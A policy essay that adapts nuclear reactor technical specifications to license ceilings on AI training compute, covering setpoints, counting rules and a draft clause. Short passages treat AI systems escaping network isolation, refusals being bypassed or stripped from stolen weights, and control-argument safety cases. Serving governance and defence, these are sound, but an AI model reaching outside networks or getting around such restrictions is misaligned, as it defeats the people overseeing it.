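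| Level | Pressure | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 2,235 psig | Heaters and water sprays hold the pressure steady |
| Power-operated relief valves | About 2,300 psig | The valves open and let steam out |
| Automatic reactor trip | Above the relief valves' setting | The control rods drop into the core |
| Safety valves | 2,485 psig | Spring-loaded valves open without any outside signal |
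| Safety limit | 2,735 psig | The crew must restore the pressure and shut down |

The normal setting comes from an NRC training manual, and the relief-valve setting comes from the NRC's *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability*. According to the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual*, the relief valves open first so that a modest rise in pressure doesn't trip the reactor or open the safety valves.

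The safety limit is based on the strength of the equipment. The coolant system's design pressure is 2,500 psia (pressure measured from a vacuum, which reads about 15 higher than psig). The engineering code for the vessel permits a temporary rise to 110% of design pressure, and an older code for the piping permits 120%. The safety limit uses the lower allowance, which gives 2,750 psia, or 2,735 psig. In the NRC model, this is one of the values each plant fills in for itself.

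Engineers then have to show that the pressure will stay below the limit in an accident. They size the safety valves for a complete loss of the turbine's load. The turbine stops taking steam while the core is still producing heat, so the coolant pressure climbs. Analysts assume that the loss of load does not itself trip the reactor. They also ignore the relief valves, the sprays and several other systems that would probably help. If the safety valves can hold the pressure below 2,735 psig on those assumptions, they should also hold it there in milder cases.

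The safety valves need an LCO because this analysis depends on them. It does not depend on the relief valves, but another accident analysis may. In 1983 the NRC found that plants rely on the relief valves after a steam generator tube breaks, and questioned whether valves without a safety rating were good enough for that. Engineers therefore have to check each accident separately. The correct setting can vary with the state of the plant. In most plants the relief valves also protect the reactor when it is cold, and they then open at about 500 psig.

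If the pressure exceeds the limit in Mode 1 or 2, the crew has one hour to bring it back down and reach Mode 3. In Modes 3, 4 and 5 the crew has only five minutes to bring it down, because the vessel may be colder and cold steel is more brittle. The crew doesn't have to cool the plant further, because cooling would put more stress on the metal. The restart needs the NRC's authorization, as it does after any breach of a safety limit.

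A safety limit can also be a formula. The model's limit on temperature at the center of the fuel is 5,080 °F for fresh fuel and falls by 58 °F for every 10,000 megawatt-days of energy produced per metric ton of uranium, reaching 4,906 °F after 30,000 megawatt-days per ton. A limit can also allow for some uncertainty. Engineers design for at least a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest fuel pellet does not melt at its center. A compute ceiling could likewise fall on a published schedule as developers learn to do more with less computation, and its drafters could state how confident they are in it.

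### Subtracting the measurement error

A pressure gauge may read low and a valve may open late, so engineers set protective devices below the pressure that the analysis allows. At NuScale they start with an analytical limit from the accident analysis and derive from it a limiting trip setpoint. From that they derive the nominal setpoint that technicians use. In simplified form:

setpoint = analytical limit − instrument error − any extra margin

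The same subtraction applies to reactor power. Suppose engineers have analyzed accidents that start from 3,060 megawatts, and the plant's instruments may understate its power by up to 2%. The license can then allow an indicated power of 3,000 megawatts. If better instruments reduced that error to 0.5%, the license could allow about 3,045 megawatts without any change to the accident analysis.

The error allowance has to be realistic. The NRC's *Issue 165* reports that most safety and relief valves of the types agency staff examined had drifted by more than the 1% tolerance, many of them by more than 3%. A valve set at 2,485 psig that drifted up by 3% would open about 75 psi too high, using up 30% of the 250 psi between its setting and the safety limit.

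For a training-compute ceiling, let *L* be the ceiling, *e* the largest fraction by which the true total can exceed the counter's reading, *r* the cluster's speed and *t* the time needed to stop the job. The software must halt the job when the counter reaches

*H* = (*L* − *rt*) / (1 + *e*)

With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, an error of 5%, and a cluster that runs at 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and takes one hour to stop, *H* is roughly 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hour adds 1.44 × 10²² FLOP, about 0.014% of the ceiling. With a 20% error, *H* would fall to 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer would lose a sixth of the permitted run.

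Almost all of the margin allows for error in the counter. Coolant pressure can rise faster than a crew can react, but this cluster would take about two weeks to get from the 5% halt point to the ceiling, even if the counter were exact. A developer could therefore use more of its allowance by improving its counting, which depends first on rules for which operations count. The margin prevents an accidental overrun but does not justify the choice of 10²⁶.

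### Limits tied to safety functions

Criterion 1 refers to a coolant pressure boundary, which a computing facility doesn't have. Part 53 of the NRC's regulations, a licensing framework meant to suit any reactor technology, is worded more generally. Its section 53.710, *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*, bases technical specifications on safety functions, the jobs that must be done to keep an accident within set safety criteria. The applicant identifies these functions and classifies the equipment that performs them as safety-related. Every safety-related item needs an LCO and surveillance requirements.

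Section 53.710 also requires two broader kinds of limit. Operating limits cover values that, if exceeded, could stop the plant from performing a required safety function. Inventory limits cap the radioactive material in the reactor and its supporting systems, so that a design-basis accident can't release enough to exceed the safety criteria.

Some equipment matters for safety but is not classified as safety-related. Section 53.710 leaves this equipment out of the technical specifications but requires control measures for it. The licensee must say who may change its configuration, and every part of the organization affected by a change must be notified of it and approve it.

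This wording adapts more easily to AI. A computing facility's safety functions might include preventing model weights from leaving, preventing AI systems from acting on outside networks, and stopping a job on command. These functions stay the same whatever chips the operator buys. An inventory limit could list the models whose weights the operator may store on site, since nobody can steal weights from a facility that doesn't store them. But the NRC can calculate an inventory limit because it has safety criteria for a release and methods for estimating one, and AI regulators would need equivalents of both.

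### Barriers, accidents and starting conditions for AI

A reactor analysis assumes starting conditions, such as power and coolant pressure, and then an event that challenges a barrier. Engineers calculate whether the barrier holds and how much radioactive material escapes. The table is a first attempt to apply the same steps to a computing facility. Its events are examples, and a real analysis would need many more.

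| Event | Barrier | Assumed at the start | What analysts must calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder steals a model's weights | Access controls on stored weights | The model's capabilities are below a stated level | The harm an intruder could do with the copy |
| An AI system under test reaches an outside network | Network isolation | Isolation, monitoring and the shutdown control all work | What the system can do before staff stop it |
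| A customer gets around a model's refusals | Refusal training and monitoring of use | The operator can see misuse and cut off access | The harm done before access ends |

The barriers are less independent than they look, because an intruder who stole the weights could probably also remove the model's safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites work in which researchers did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with public weights, for under $200 of computing. An analysis of theft should therefore leave out the model's refusal training, much as the pressure analysis leaves out the relief valves.

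A drafter can fill in the first three columns with some care, but the last is much harder. An engineer can calculate a peak pressure from the reactor's power and the valve settings, then compare it with 2,735 psig. Nobody can calculate the harm from a stolen model with similar confidence, and there is no agreed figure to compare it with.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a way to get such a figure. A regulator or company first states how much risk it will accept, as a likelihood and a severity of harm. It then develops risk models that trace how a capability could lead to harm, and uses them to work out the level of capability at which the risk would become unacceptable without further safeguards.

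Other industries have risk figures to start from. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once per billion flight-hours. For UK nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Koessler and colleagues note that US nuclear regulators use their safety goals to decide which safety measures to require. A compute regulator could likewise keep the risk figure in the supporting analysis and put an engineering limit in the license.

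AI companies have done only part of this work. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 of them committed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, which they could define by capability, estimated risk or other factors. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the framework 20% for defining risk tolerance, partly because OpenAI does not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition of severe harm. The definition corresponds to a reactor's safety criterion and the thresholds to its limits, but no calculation connects them.

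Even if a risk figure were available, companies could manipulate the calculation. Koessler and colleagues note that a threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that a risk was acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. They would use risk thresholds to inform decisions, but not to determine them until the estimates improve.

### Compute as a proxy for risk

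Training compute is the easiest of these quantities to put in a license, but Koessler and colleagues argue that it should not determine whether an activity may go ahead. Risk depends on what a model can do, on how many people would misuse it and how capable they are, and on how well society has prepared. Capability is therefore an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute is only a proxy for capability. Two models can take the same number of operations to train but have different capabilities, for example if one is trained on weather records and the other on virology papers and computer code.

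They would use compute as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny and some early precautions, such as better security. A capability threshold would then determine when a developer must add safeguards or pause. They think the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order on AI used compute properly, since crossing the thresholds in both mainly triggered duties to report, test and secure models.

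The main reply is that a developer can forecast a run's compute before training starts and measure it during training, but nobody can test the capabilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. Koessler and colleagues accept that compute is easy to measure and to forecast early. If a license has to restrict a training run before it begins, compute is the most practical quantity to limit, even if its connection to harm is weak.

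A drafter can respect both points by using compute to determine when a developer must test a model. Reactor specifications already require checks of this kind. Operators must compare measured with predicted core reactivity after each refueling before the plant enters Mode 1, and periodically after that. A compute license could require the developer to stop a run at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, test the model for listed capabilities, and continue only if the results fall below stated levels. It could also require another test each time the total doubled.

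This design works only as well as the tests do, and it doesn't specify what a regulator should do if nobody trusts them enough to let a run continue. A fixed ceiling may then be reasonable, and reactor practice suggests how to justify one. A reactor's licensed power is the highest power for which the operator has shown the plant to be acceptably safe, less an allowance for error, rather than the power at which an accident starts. A regulator could apply the same principle to compute, setting the ceiling at perhaps twice the compute of the largest model that outside experts have tested thoroughly. A developer that wanted to exceed the ceiling would have to submit new evidence and request an amendment.

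That argument partly explains why a ceiling shouldn't be ten times higher, since a developer using ten times the compute would be well outside the range anyone had examined. A ceiling set this way also fits the objection by Koessler and colleagues better than one meant to mark the start of danger, because exceeding it calls for more scrutiny. Choosing a factor of two would still be a judgment. The argument also depends on models trained with similar compute having similar capabilities, which becomes less true as algorithms improve.

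### A limit on capability itself

Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation in the United States, would limit capability directly. Their paper is mainly about who should have access to AI systems, but it also proposes a "Capability Boundary", *C* ≤ *C*max, under which nobody should build or deploy a system above *C*max, whoever the users are. The boundary comes from the foundation's "SAFE AI Operating Point", its name for the upper limit of capability and autonomy beyond which humans could not keep effective control.

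The proposal can't yet supply a license limit. Toh and Jain neither give a value for *C*max nor derive one, and refer instead to a technical report that their own foundation issued in August 2026. They list training compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous capabilities as indicators of *C*, but give no rule for combining them into one number. The curves in their figures are illustrative. Some of the notation also suggests more precision than the paper has. The paper writes the effect of rising autonomy on access as a partial derivative, which requires a continuous quantity, but its autonomy scale has five ranked levels.

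A rule against building a system above *C*max also has a timing problem, because someone must know the system's capability before training. Compute is the only one of the three indicators available by then, and Toh and Jain say it should set "a floor, not a ceiling" when a regulator assigns a system to an access tier. Under that rule, a very large run can put a system in a stricter tier, but a small run doesn't prove that it belongs in a more lenient one. Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar filter.

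The paper's formula for access is more useful. It caps the breadth of access to a system, *X*, at the largest value for which the estimated risk stays at or below a tolerance, *R*max, chosen by the regulator. Wider access raises the risk because it weakens the operator's control. Reactor engineers also start from a tolerable outcome and work back to an operating limit. But Toh and Jain don't specify the risk function, which is the part that requires an accident analysis.

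### Safety cases as the missing analysis

A safety case might supply some of that analysis. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one for a widely deployed model, built on an "inability argument" that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The sketch divides this claim into a set of capability red lines and calls for evidence that the model hasn't crossed them. The paper offers the sketch only as an illustration and does not claim that such a case would be sound or sufficient, even for near-term systems.

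If an inability argument succeeds, the license needs few safeguards, because even a stolen copy would be harmless. The main limit would be on changing the model or training it further. For a more capable model the developer needs a different argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a "control argument", which accepts that a system could cause serious harm and claims that restrictions prevent it from doing so. The example given there has three premises, and each suggests a license clause:

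| Premise of the safety case | Possible license clause |
|---|---|
| Restrictions stop the system from using its dangerous capabilities | An LCO that keeps those restrictions working whenever the system runs |
| Nobody will modify the system to get around the restrictions | A ban on fine-tuning that model without approval |
| Nobody will steal the weights | An LCO on weight security that applies even when the accelerators are idle |

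These premises play the same role as the starting assumptions and essential equipment in criteria 2 and 3. If one of them is false, the argument fails, and the operator should have to restore the safeguard or stop. A regulator could go through a control argument line by line, as the NRC staff did with NuScale's accident analyses, and check that the license has a clause to keep each premise true.

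*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* uses "intrinsic argument" both for the claim that a model can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies it and for the claim that a model has been trained to refuse harmful requests. License drafters should distinguish the two, because a thief gains little from the first model but may be able to remove the second one's refusals. A license that treated them alike could omit weight security requirements where they matter most.

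Safety cases of this kind are more useful for identifying what to limit than for setting numbers. A claim such as "Nobody will steal the weights" is either true or false, and a regulator can't derive a repair deadline from it. To decide whether an access control may be out of service for an hour or a week, the regulator would need estimates of how much the outage raises the chance of theft and how much harm the stolen model could do. The developer would have to add those estimates to the safety case, and someone without a stake in the training run would have to check them.

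## Writing a ceiling on training compute

A ceiling makes it unlawful to use more than a stated amount of computation to train one model. By contrast, a developer may cross the best-known compute thresholds in law, but takes on new duties by doing so.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and classes it as a model with "systemic risk". PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or is expected to meet it. The provider must also report its compute estimate and how it made the estimate. The threshold does not stop the provider from continuing to 10²⁶ FLOP or beyond.

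According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission can fine a provider that breaches these duties up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall the model from the market. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). But a provider that carries out its duties can train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP without breaking any rule.

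This difference affects how carefully a drafter must define the count. The European Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that the provider judges accurate to within 30%, so a provider that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵ and crossed the threshold without knowing it. When the threshold triggers a duty to notify, this error only makes the notification late, but with a ceiling it would lead either to an unlawful run or to the developer leaving much of its permitted compute unused.

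### Proposed ceilings

Actual ceilings appear mainly in drafts of international agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also bans post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP, because many models above the main ceiling already exist and developers have released the weights of some.

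*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares these numbers with those in three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

| Proposal | Ban on total FLOP | Ban on FLOP/s | Lower tier, total FLOP | Lower tier, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (post-training 10²³) | None | 10²², monitoring | 16 H100s, monitoring |
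| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵, license | 10¹⁷, license |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵, license | 10¹⁸, license |

The ceilings on total compute differ by a factor of a thousand. GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would have been illegal under the first two proposals and would have used 2% of the allowance under the others. Scher and colleagues set their ceiling slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, to allow for better algorithms. They call their figures best guesses, and use compute as a stand-in for capability, which they would rather limit directly.

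Their precedent for a numerical cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They argue that numbers prevent disputes over qualitative language. That is true of a word like "dangerous", but people can still dispute how to count. Two honest engineers can calculate totals for the same training run that differ by a third, as the cases below show.

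### Capping a total or capping a rate

Reactor operators track both thermal power, which is a rate, and burnup, which is the total energy the fuel has produced so far per metric ton of uranium. A reactor that runs at 3,000 megawatts with 90 tons of uranium adds about 33 megawatt-days per ton each day and reaches 10,000 in 300 days. At half the power, reaching the same burnup would take 600 days.

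A cluster's FLOP/s is like reactor power, and the total FLOP used to train a model is like burnup. An inspector can check a limit on FLOP/s on any day by counting the accelerators and multiplying by their rated speed. To check a limit on total FLOP, the inspector needs records of the computation from the beginning of the run. If a week of records is missing, no later measurement of the hardware can replace it.

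Burnup is also a property of the fuel rather than the reactor, so fuel keeps its burnup during a year in storage. A model's training compute total should likewise follow its weights when the developer moves them to another cluster. But a developer can copy weights, unlike fuel, so several models may share part of one training history.

A rate limit sets a minimum time for reaching a given total, though it doesn't cap the total itself. If *L* is the total that the drafter wants to prevent and *R* is the highest permitted rate, the shortest possible run that reaches *L* lasts *L*/*R* seconds. The limits that Miotti and colleagues propose in *A Narrow Path* give 10²⁷/10¹⁹, or 10⁸ seconds, which is a little over three years. Aguirre's give 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. (Each proposal's lower tier has the same ratio.) Real clusters run below their peak speed, and at 40% of peak the times are about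 eight years and 289 days. The rate limit in *A Narrow Path* would therefore prevent most of the runs that its ceiling forbids, since few developers would wait eight years for a model. Aguirre's rate limit allows a run short enough to be practical, so his total needs its own enforcement.

A rate limit also restricts computing that has nothing to do with training. At the H100's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s allows about 10,100 accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility of roughly that size draws 10 megawatts, which is tiny compared with the 5 gigawatts Belfield projected for a single future training run. If the limit applied to whole facilities, a company that used its accelerators only to answer customers' questions would have to spread them over many sites. A limit on the speed of one training job would be narrower, but an inspector would have to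 find out which accelerators were working together.

Scher and colleagues use a rate for the more modest purpose of deciding which clusters to monitor. Any cluster faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility under monitoring. Smaller clusters can stay outside the system because they are too slow to matter much. Sixteen H100s at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring of training runs begins, and two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴.

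For a compute license, a limit on total compute is better than a limit on rate because the total applies to the model. The rate is most useful for checking the total. An inspector who knows a cluster's peak speed can calculate the most computation it could have done since a given date. If that amount is below the limit, the inspector can ignore the operator's records.

### Two ways to count

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines contains detailed official rules for counting training compute. They apply in the EU and were written for a threshold that triggers duties, but a drafter of a ceiling can start from them. The Commission allows two methods. The first works from the hardware:

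*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* the number of chips, *L* the time in seconds, *H* each chip's peak speed, and *U* the average utilization. For one unnamed model, the Commission multiplies 370,000 hours of H100 time by 989 teraFLOP/s and 50% utilization to get 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

The second method works from the model's design. For some large language models in which every parameter takes part in processing every token (a word or part of a word), the Commission gives the approximation

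*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Another of its examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which makes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A model with a trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

An inspector can use one method to check the other, but the two do not measure quite the same thing. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and calculates them again when it needs them. The Commission leaves this recomputation out of the count. The factor of 6 covers roughly 2 operations per parameter and token for running the model forward and 4 for calculating how to adjust the parameters. If the software repeats the whole forward calculation, the chips do 8 operations where the formula counts 6, so a counter on the hardware will read a third higher.

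"Utilization" also needs a definition. The hardware formula needs the share of peak speed that a chip achieves, but engineers sometimes use the word for the share of time the chip is doing anything, which may be close to 100% on a chip that achieves 40% of its peak speed. An operator who entered the wrong figure would overstate the total by a factor of two or more, and the software would halt the run early.

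### Which operations count

The European Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. It gives examples rather than a complete list, which it says is not feasible because methods change too quickly. The right-hand column shows how a ceiling might treat the same cases.

| Computation | European Commission | Suggested rule for a ceiling |
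|---|---|---|
| Any update of the model's weights | Counts | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Count |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Count if the licensee generated it |
| Earlier training of weights that the model starts from or merges | Counts | Count each operation once |
| Training the parent model in distillation | Need not count | Count unless the regulator has accepted tests of the parent |
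| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | Need not count | Count what the licensee added for this model |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Need not count | Leave out |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | Need not count | Leave out if the weights and data are discarded |
| Recomputation to save memory | Need not count | Count |

The suggested rules are stricter in several places because a developer close to a ceiling has a much stronger reason to move computation into an exempt category than a developer close to the EU threshold, who can cross it and accept the duties that follow.

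Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, since the developer needed them all to find the 10. It exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. Under a ceiling, a company could use 10²⁵ FLOP to generate a dataset, then publish it to remove that amount from its total. Its competitors would get the data, but the company might accept that to continue a run. A license can prevent this by counting the compute for all synthetic data the licensee generates, published or not.

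In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The compute used for the adjustments clearly counts under the Commission's rule. The compute used for the attempts should count too, either because the attempts contribute to capability or because they amount to private synthetic data. The guidelines exempt the compute used to train a reward model, which scores the attempts, but do not address the compute used to run it. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning and self-play in their definition of a training run. Their definition does not mention synthetic data generated before the run begins, so a developer could move work to that stage.

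Distillation is harder to account for. A developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger parent, and the student acquires some of the parent's ability with much less computation. The Commission does not count the parent's training. If a ceiling followed that rule, a developer could train one model up to the limit, use it to teach a second, train the second up to the limit, and so on. Each model would comply, although the last would benefit from several times the permitted computation. If every parent counted, a small model that took little computation to train might be illegal from the start because a large model had taught it, and a developer who used someone else's model as a parent might have no way to learn its total. The rule in the table is a compromise that lets a parent drop out of the count once its abilities are known, which assumes that the tests are good.

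A compute ceiling needs a definition of an abandoned run. Suppose a run goes wrong at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the engineers return to a saved copy of the weights from 4 × 10²⁵ and continue. Under the Commission's general rule, the last 10²⁵ FLOP arguably doesn't count, because it contributed nothing to the final model. Counting it is simpler, because an inspector would otherwise have to judge whether the developer really discarded everything it learned from that stretch. The license can leave out a run that the developer deletes entirely, provided that no later model uses the run's weights or data.

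The limit must also prevent a developer from resetting the count by renaming a model. The Commission handles this well by including the compute that produced a model's starting weights in its total. The agreement by Scher and colleagues is less clear, because it limits "any post-training run" to 10²³ FLOP but doesn't add up successive runs on the same model. On a literal reading, ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP would each be legal. The monitors would see these runs, because each is above 10²² FLOP, but they would have no explicit limit on the total to enforce.

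Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes another EU rule, under which a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. That is a sensible way to allocate paperwork, but a ceiling that used the same rule would start a new count for each company. A second company could then add up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a model already trained with 9 × 10²⁵.

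A license should also say that each operation counts only once when models are merged. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, makes two copies, trains each on different material with another 10²⁵ FLOP, and then averages their weights. Each copy has a total of 7 × 10²⁵, and adding the two totals gives 1.4 × 10²⁶, but that counts the first 6 × 10²⁵ twice. The accelerators performed only 8 × 10²⁵ operations.

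The last case is a training run split across sites. The draft condition on logging servers, in the discussion of how to read an LCO, had a similar gap. Attaching the compute total to the model avoids this problem because operations count wherever they take place. But each facility can record only its own share, so a license could require that weights arrive with a signed record of their total so far, and forbid the operator to train any model without one. For their cluster limit, Scher and colleagues treat chips as connected if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work together. Without the last criterion, a developer could avoid the cluster limit by keeping each link just below the bandwidth threshold.

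### Converting unlike things into one number

Reactor engineers have to add up unlike quantities when they limit radioactive iodine in the coolant. Leaking fuel releases several isotopes of iodine, which can all collect in the thyroid gland, but some do far more damage than others for the same amount of radioactivity. The NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse plants therefore define "dose equivalent I-131" as the concentration of iodine-131 that would, by itself, give a person who inhaled it the same dose as the mixture in the coolant. The definition lists the isotopes to include and names the published table of conversion factors that the plant must use. The LCO can then set a single limit, and the suggested value in the model specifications is 1 microcurie per gram of coolant.

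In simplified form, the calculation is

dose equivalent = *A*₁ × *f*₁ + *A*₂ × *f*₂ + …

where each *A* is the measured concentration of an isotope and each *f* is its factor, with iodine-131 set at 1. Suppose a sample contains 0.8 microcuries per gram of iodine-131 and 1.0 of iodine-133. If the table gives iodine-133 a factor of 0.17, the result is 0.97 and the plant meets the limit. If another table gives it 0.27, the result is 1.07 and the plant does not. Both tables could be respectable science. The limit is enforceable because the license says which one to use.

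Scher and colleagues do something similar for chips. They express a cluster's speed in H100-equivalents, counting one H100 as 989 teraFLOP/s at 16-bit precision. A rate limit needs a conversion like this because chips differ in speed, but a limit on total operations does not, because an operation of a given kind is the same on any chip.

Both kinds of limit need a rule for number formats. Computers can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise, but chips process them faster. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. US export controls and the MIRI agreement use a measure of chip speed called total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by bit length. A license that weighted a training total the same way would count an 8-bit operation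 as half a 16-bit one. For FLOP totals, however, Scher and colleagues use either the 16-bit equivalent or the plain number of operations, whichever is higher. They don't say how to calculate the equivalent, so the last column below assumes it is proportional to bit length.

| Format | Equal counting | By bit length | Whichever is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 16-bit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
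| 8-bit | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4-bit | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

"Whichever is higher" is still ambiguous when a run mixes formats. For example, a run might use 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 32-bit and 6 × 10²⁵ in 8-bit. The plain count is 8 × 10²⁵, and the 16-bit equivalent is 4 × 10²⁵ plus 3 × 10²⁵, or 7 × 10²⁵, so the higher total is 8 × 10²⁵. But if the rule applies to each operation separately, as in the table, the result is 4 × 10²⁵ plus 6 × 10²⁵, or 10²⁶. Under a ceiling of 9 × 10²⁵, the run would be legal only on the first reading.

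The iodine factors estimate harm to the thyroid. An equivalent factor for an 8-bit operation would measure how much it contributes to a model's capability relative to a 16-bit operation, which probably varies with the training method. Bit length instead measures roughly how much work the chip does. If a developer can train nearly the same model in 8-bit as in 16-bit, counting each 8-bit operation as half an operation would almost double the permitted training. Counting them equally is therefore safer for formats of 16 bits or fewer. Nobody can derive this rule from the risk, but like the iodine table, it is a convention that everyone can apply.

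### A run that reaches the ceiling in 29 days

Suppose a developer has a cluster of 100,000 H100s and a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP. At the price that Scher and colleagues give, the accelerators alone cost about $3 billion. They run at 40% of their peak speed in a 16-bit format, so the cluster does

100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

This comes to about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so the run reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after a little over 29 days.

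If the true total can be up to 10% above the reading and the job takes one hour to stop, the formula from the discussion of measurement error gives a halt setting of 9.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run reaches that setting on day 27.

| True total may exceed the reading by | Halt setting | Days from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 28.6 |
| 10% | 9.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 26.6 |
| 30% | 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 22.5 |

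The last row uses the error the European Commission allows. Cutting the error to 10% would give the developer four more days on a $3 billion cluster.

However, the operator must demonstrate the 10% figure. Suppose the operator calculates compute by assuming 40% utilization and multiplying by the time elapsed, but the engineers have tuned the software so that the cluster achieves 50%. The cluster then passes 10²⁶ FLOP during day 24. By the time the operator's total reaches the halt setting, the true total is about 13% over the ceiling. Utilization can change from day to day, so the license should require the operator to measure it throughout the run.

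An inspector can also use elapsed time as a cruder check that doesn't depend on utilization. At full theoretical speed, the cluster would need 11.7 days to do 10²⁶ operations in a 16-bit format, and about half that in 8-bit. If a model began training from scratch five days ago, and only on this cluster, it is below the ceiling regardless of what is in the logs. Once a run has lasted long enough to reach the ceiling at full speed, the inspector needs the records.

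### A draft clause

The clause below puts these choices together. The ceiling, the error allowance and the completion times are placeholders.

1. *Limit.* The counted operations of any one model shall not exceed 1.0 × 10²⁶.
2. *Halt setting.* The facility's software shall stop every job that adds to a model's total when the recorded total reaches 9.1 × 10²⁵.
3. *Applicability.* Items 1 and 2 apply whenever a job at the facility updates a model's weights or generates data for training one.
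4. *Counted operations.* These are all arithmetic operations that accelerators carry out, at any site, to update the model's weights, to generate or score attempts in reinforcement learning, to train a reward model for it, or to generate synthetic training data for it. Operations count even if the licensee repeats them, discards their results or publishes the data.
5. *Number formats.* Each operation on numbers of 16 bits or fewer counts as one. Each operation on longer numbers counts as the bit length divided by 16.
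6. *Inherited totals.* A model that starts from or combines existing weights inherits their counted operations. A model trained on outputs that the licensee obtained from another model for that purpose also inherits the other model's total, unless the regulator has accepted tests of that model. Each operation counts once.
7. *Exclusions.* Evaluations that do not change the weights do not count. Nor do separate experiments, if no later model uses their weights or data.

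| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| A. Recorded total at or above the halt setting | A.1 Verify that every job adding to the total has stopped | 1 hour |
| B. Record incomplete for any period | B.1 Add the most operations that the accelerators could have done in that period | 24 hours |
| C. The operator has not completed A.1 or B.1 in time | C.1 Switch off the accelerators running the jobs | 1 hour |
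| D. Total above the limit | D.1 Stop every job that adds to the total | Immediately |
| | AND D.2 Notify the regulator, and resume training only with its authorization | 1 hour |

Condition B treats any period with missing records as if the cluster had run at its 16-bit peak. In the example, one day of missing records would add 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two and a half times the cluster's normal daily compute, so an operator would have no reason to let a logging server fail near the end of a run. Condition D follows the reactor rule for safety limits. Scher and colleagues include a similar provision, under which a run found above the threshold must halt and may resume only with the approval of the agreement's technical body.

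The draft does much better than the bare words "training compute" on the first test of precision, which is whether the clause limits a defined quantity. Items 4 and 5 settle most of the cases that would otherwise cause arguments. Item 6 is the weak point, because model outputs are now all over the public internet, and an inspector applying the words "for that purpose" would have to establish why a developer collected a particular set of them.

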